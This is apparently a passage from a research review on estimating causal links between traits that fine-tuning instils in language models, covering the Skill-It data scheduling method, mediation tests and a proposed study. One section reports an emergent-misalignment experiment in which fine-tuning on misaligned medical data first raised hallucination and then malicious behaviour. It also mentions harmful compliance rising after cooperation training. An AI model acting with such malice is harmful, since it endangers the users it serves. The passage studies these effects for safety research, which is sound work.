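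They did not test for influence in the reverse direction. Training on mathematics often damages other abilities, so they considered it difficult to change mathematical ability on its own. The claim that the influence runs only one way therefore rests on the statistical model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) fits hidden capabilities to scores from the same leaderboard and warns that such a "purely observational" model limits any causal interpretation.

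The top of the hierarchy also depends on the choice of models. In a blog post about the study, Jin and colleagues report that adding two smaller base models turned the first capability into a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, while the link from instruction following to mathematics remained. The same could happen with dispositions. A node called "warmth" in one set of models might represent a mixture of warmth and agreement in another.

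### Skill-It and the scheduling of data

An older system used a directed graph of skills to set a training schedule. In *Skill-it! A data-driven skills framework for understanding and training language models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) drew an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model needs no more data to learn B from an even mixture of A and B than from B alone. To find these arrows, they proposed training on every skill and every pair of skills for the same number of steps. If B's loss is lower after training on the pair than after training on B alone, they add an arrow from A to B, weighted by the difference.

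Unlike spillover, this measures whether A makes training on B more effective, which can be a reason to put A first. But training on every pair takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues also offered a shortcut, which is to train briefly on A alone and draw an arrow if B's loss falls. The shortcut measures ordinary spillover, so it loses the information most relevant to order.

Whether a graph was useful depended on how the data was divided into skills. When the skills were the instruction types in one dataset, 97.4% of the possible arrows were present, and random sampling works about as well as anything in that case. When the skills were the sources in a collection of legal texts, only 3.9% of the arrows were present, so the best way to learn a skill is to train on that skill. A collection of tasks grouped by category fell in between, at 42.7%.

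The arrows also did not always match human ideas about prerequisites. A small model learning three-digit addition needed 32% fewer steps to learn the ones digit when it was also trained on the tens digit, even though people don't need the tens digit to work out the ones digit. A graph of dispositions based on what their names mean could therefore be wrong.

Skill-It then adjusts the mixture of data during training. If p_i is the share of data for skill i, A_ij is the weight of the arrow from i to j, and L_j is the current loss on j, the update is

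p_i ← p_i · exp(η Σ_j A_ij L_j)

followed by rescaling so that the shares add up to 1. A skill receives more data when it influences skills that the model has not yet learned. In one test, Skill-It reduced the loss on stance detection, the task of judging whether a text supports or opposes a claim, by 13.6% compared with training on that task alone. Much of the gain came simply from including the right related skills, with a smaller contribution from changing the mixture over time.

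The approach would need changes to work for dispositions. Chen and colleagues designed the graph to find skills that help one another, but developers are often more worried about training one disposition and making another worse, such as the rise in harmful compliance after cooperation training.

### Does the trait that appears first cause the next?

Another approach is to watch several traits during one training run and see which changes first. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an ICLR workshop paper, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data, using normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions of each. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, and a judge model scored each one from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malicious behaviour.

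With misaligned medical data, hallucination began rising at step 2. Malicious behaviour appeared at steps 14 to 16 and by step 20 had reached scores of 31 in the mild version and 47 in the strong one. Park and colleagues say hallucination led by 18 to 22 checkpoints and call it a "canary in the coal mine". That lead would be 36 to 44 steps, which doesn't fit the onset times they give, so the length of the warning is unclear even though the order seems clear in the medical runs.

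The order is compatible with hallucination causing malice, but also with neither causing the other. Suppose training steadily strengthens a harmful persona from 0 to 1 over 100 steps. If the hallucination test detects the persona at 0.05 and the malice test only at 0.5, hallucination will appear at step 5 and malice at step 50. A cause could also appear after its effect if its test were less sensitive. Park and colleagues suggest that the two traits differ in difficulty, because hallucination relaxes a constraint while malice requires the model to overcome much of its safety training.

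Park and colleagues' mathematical runs are evidence against a simple causal chain from hallucination to malice. Hallucination scores rose above 60 but malicious behaviour stayed close to zero, so hallucination was not enough to produce malice in those runs. It could still contribute to malice in the medical runs. To test this, an experimenter could train on the same harmful medical answers, add examples that keep hallucination low, and check whether malice still appears. Park and colleagues did not test any interventions of this kind.

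An early signal can be useful even if it isn't a cause. A developer could pause a medical fine-tuning run when hallucination rises and test the model for other problems. But preventing the hallucination might not prevent the malice. The same signal would also have been a false alarm in mathematics.

### Too few runs, and graphs that may not transfer

Direct effects are harder to estimate than total effects because they combine several measurements. In the chain from A to B to C, suppose that each total effect has a standard error of 0.1. The direct effect of A on C then has a standard error of

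√(0.1² + (0.5 × 0.1)² + (0.8 × 0.1)²) ≈ 0.14

so the false arrow of 0.2 from the hidden persona would not even be distinguishable from zero. Han and colleagues used 100 samples per intervention in their main simulations, a cautious match for an average of 141 cells per gene in real data. Hunter and colleagues had one run per trait for each combination of method and model, and 24 traits have 552 possible arrows.

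Failed runs also do more damage here than in a plain spillover matrix, because the calculation requires a successful intervention on every trait. For example, SFT towards neuroticism failed in all three models, so that row of T is missing. A researcher could drop neuroticism from the graph, but it would then be a hidden common cause if it influences several other traits.

It is also unclear how well a graph made for one model would apply to others. Siboni and Rostami found that their transfer maps for types of task had a correlation of 0.88 between two model families, and of 0.76 to 0.92 between a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and smaller versions. With a different set of source texts, the correlation was below 0.55. This suggests that such a map reflects the training data at least as much as the model. A graph of dispositions based on one set of sample answers might not hold for another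 set, even in the same model.

### Testing whether one trait carries the effect of another

A mediation test can check a single path without estimating the whole graph. To test whether A influences C through B, an experimenter trains for A while keeping B down, for example by adding answers that show little of trait B, and then measures C. Suppressing B may change C by itself, so the test also needs a model with B suppressed and no training for A. With the numbers from the persona example, the changes in C might be:

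| | B free to change | B suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| No training for A | 0 | −0.1 |
| Training for A | +0.7 | +0.1 |

Training for A raises C by 0.7 when B can change and by 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2 when B can't. The change in B therefore accounts for 0.5 of the effect. This estimate is valid only if B is at the same level in both suppressed models, so the experimenter has to measure B and adjust the suppression until the levels match.

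The remaining 0.2 could be a direct effect or could come from a persona. To find out which, the experimenter could repeat the test with a steering vector that suppresses the suspected persona during training. If the 0.2 disappears, the persona is the better explanation, provided that a random vector of the same strength does not also remove it.

The models that Hahm and colleagues trained on invented characters would be a good first trial, because the training documents linked one behaviour to a second and the second to a third. Training that suppresses the second behaviour should weaken the path to the third. If the test can't detect a path that researchers created on purpose, it is unlikely to be reliable for natural dispositions.

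### A feasible study

A study of six dispositions would need about 185 training runs, fewer than the 240 of Hunter and colleagues:

1. Choose six traits that training can move both up and down. Train each in both directions on five separately written sets of answers (60 runs), and add five neutral runs to measure drift.
2. Calculate the total effects per point of on-target change, then the direct effects, allowing for loops. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the runs, and keep only the arrows that are consistently different from zero.
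3. Mark the other arrows as unknown instead of absent. Hyttinen, Hoyer and colleagues (2013), in *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables*, built a method that does this while allowing for both loops and hidden causes.
4. Run mediation tests on the three strongest indirect paths, with five runs for each of the two suppressed conditions (30 runs). Remove any direct arrow that these tests contradict.
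5. Train all 15 pairs of traits in both orders, with three seeds each (90 runs). Use five pairs to estimate how much of an earlier gain survives the second stage. Record forecasts for the other ten pairs before training them.

The fifth step needs an estimate of forgetting because effects in a linear causal graph simply add up, so the graph alone predicts no order effect. Suppose that training raises its own trait by 1 point, A's effect on B is 0.8, and the second stage erases half of all earlier gains. The forecasts for the final gain in B are:

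| Forecast | A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Forgetting only | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Influence and forgetting | 1.4 | 1.3 |

If we account only for forgetting, we expect B to gain much more from coming last. If we also account for the influence of A, that expected advantage nearly disappears. Testing ten new pairs, even with only three seeds per order, could show which forecast is better on average, though probably not for each pair.

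The study should also include a forecast that uses the full matrix of total effects and the same estimate of forgetting. In the linear model, T and W contain the same information, so a complete graph can't predict anything the matrix can't. A graph can do better only if dropping weak arrows removes more noise than real influence. Siboni and Rostami's transfer map did not predict order effects in general, so both forecasts have a real chance of failing. If the matrix does as well as the graph on the ten new pairs, a developer can skip causal discovery and use the measured spillover directly.
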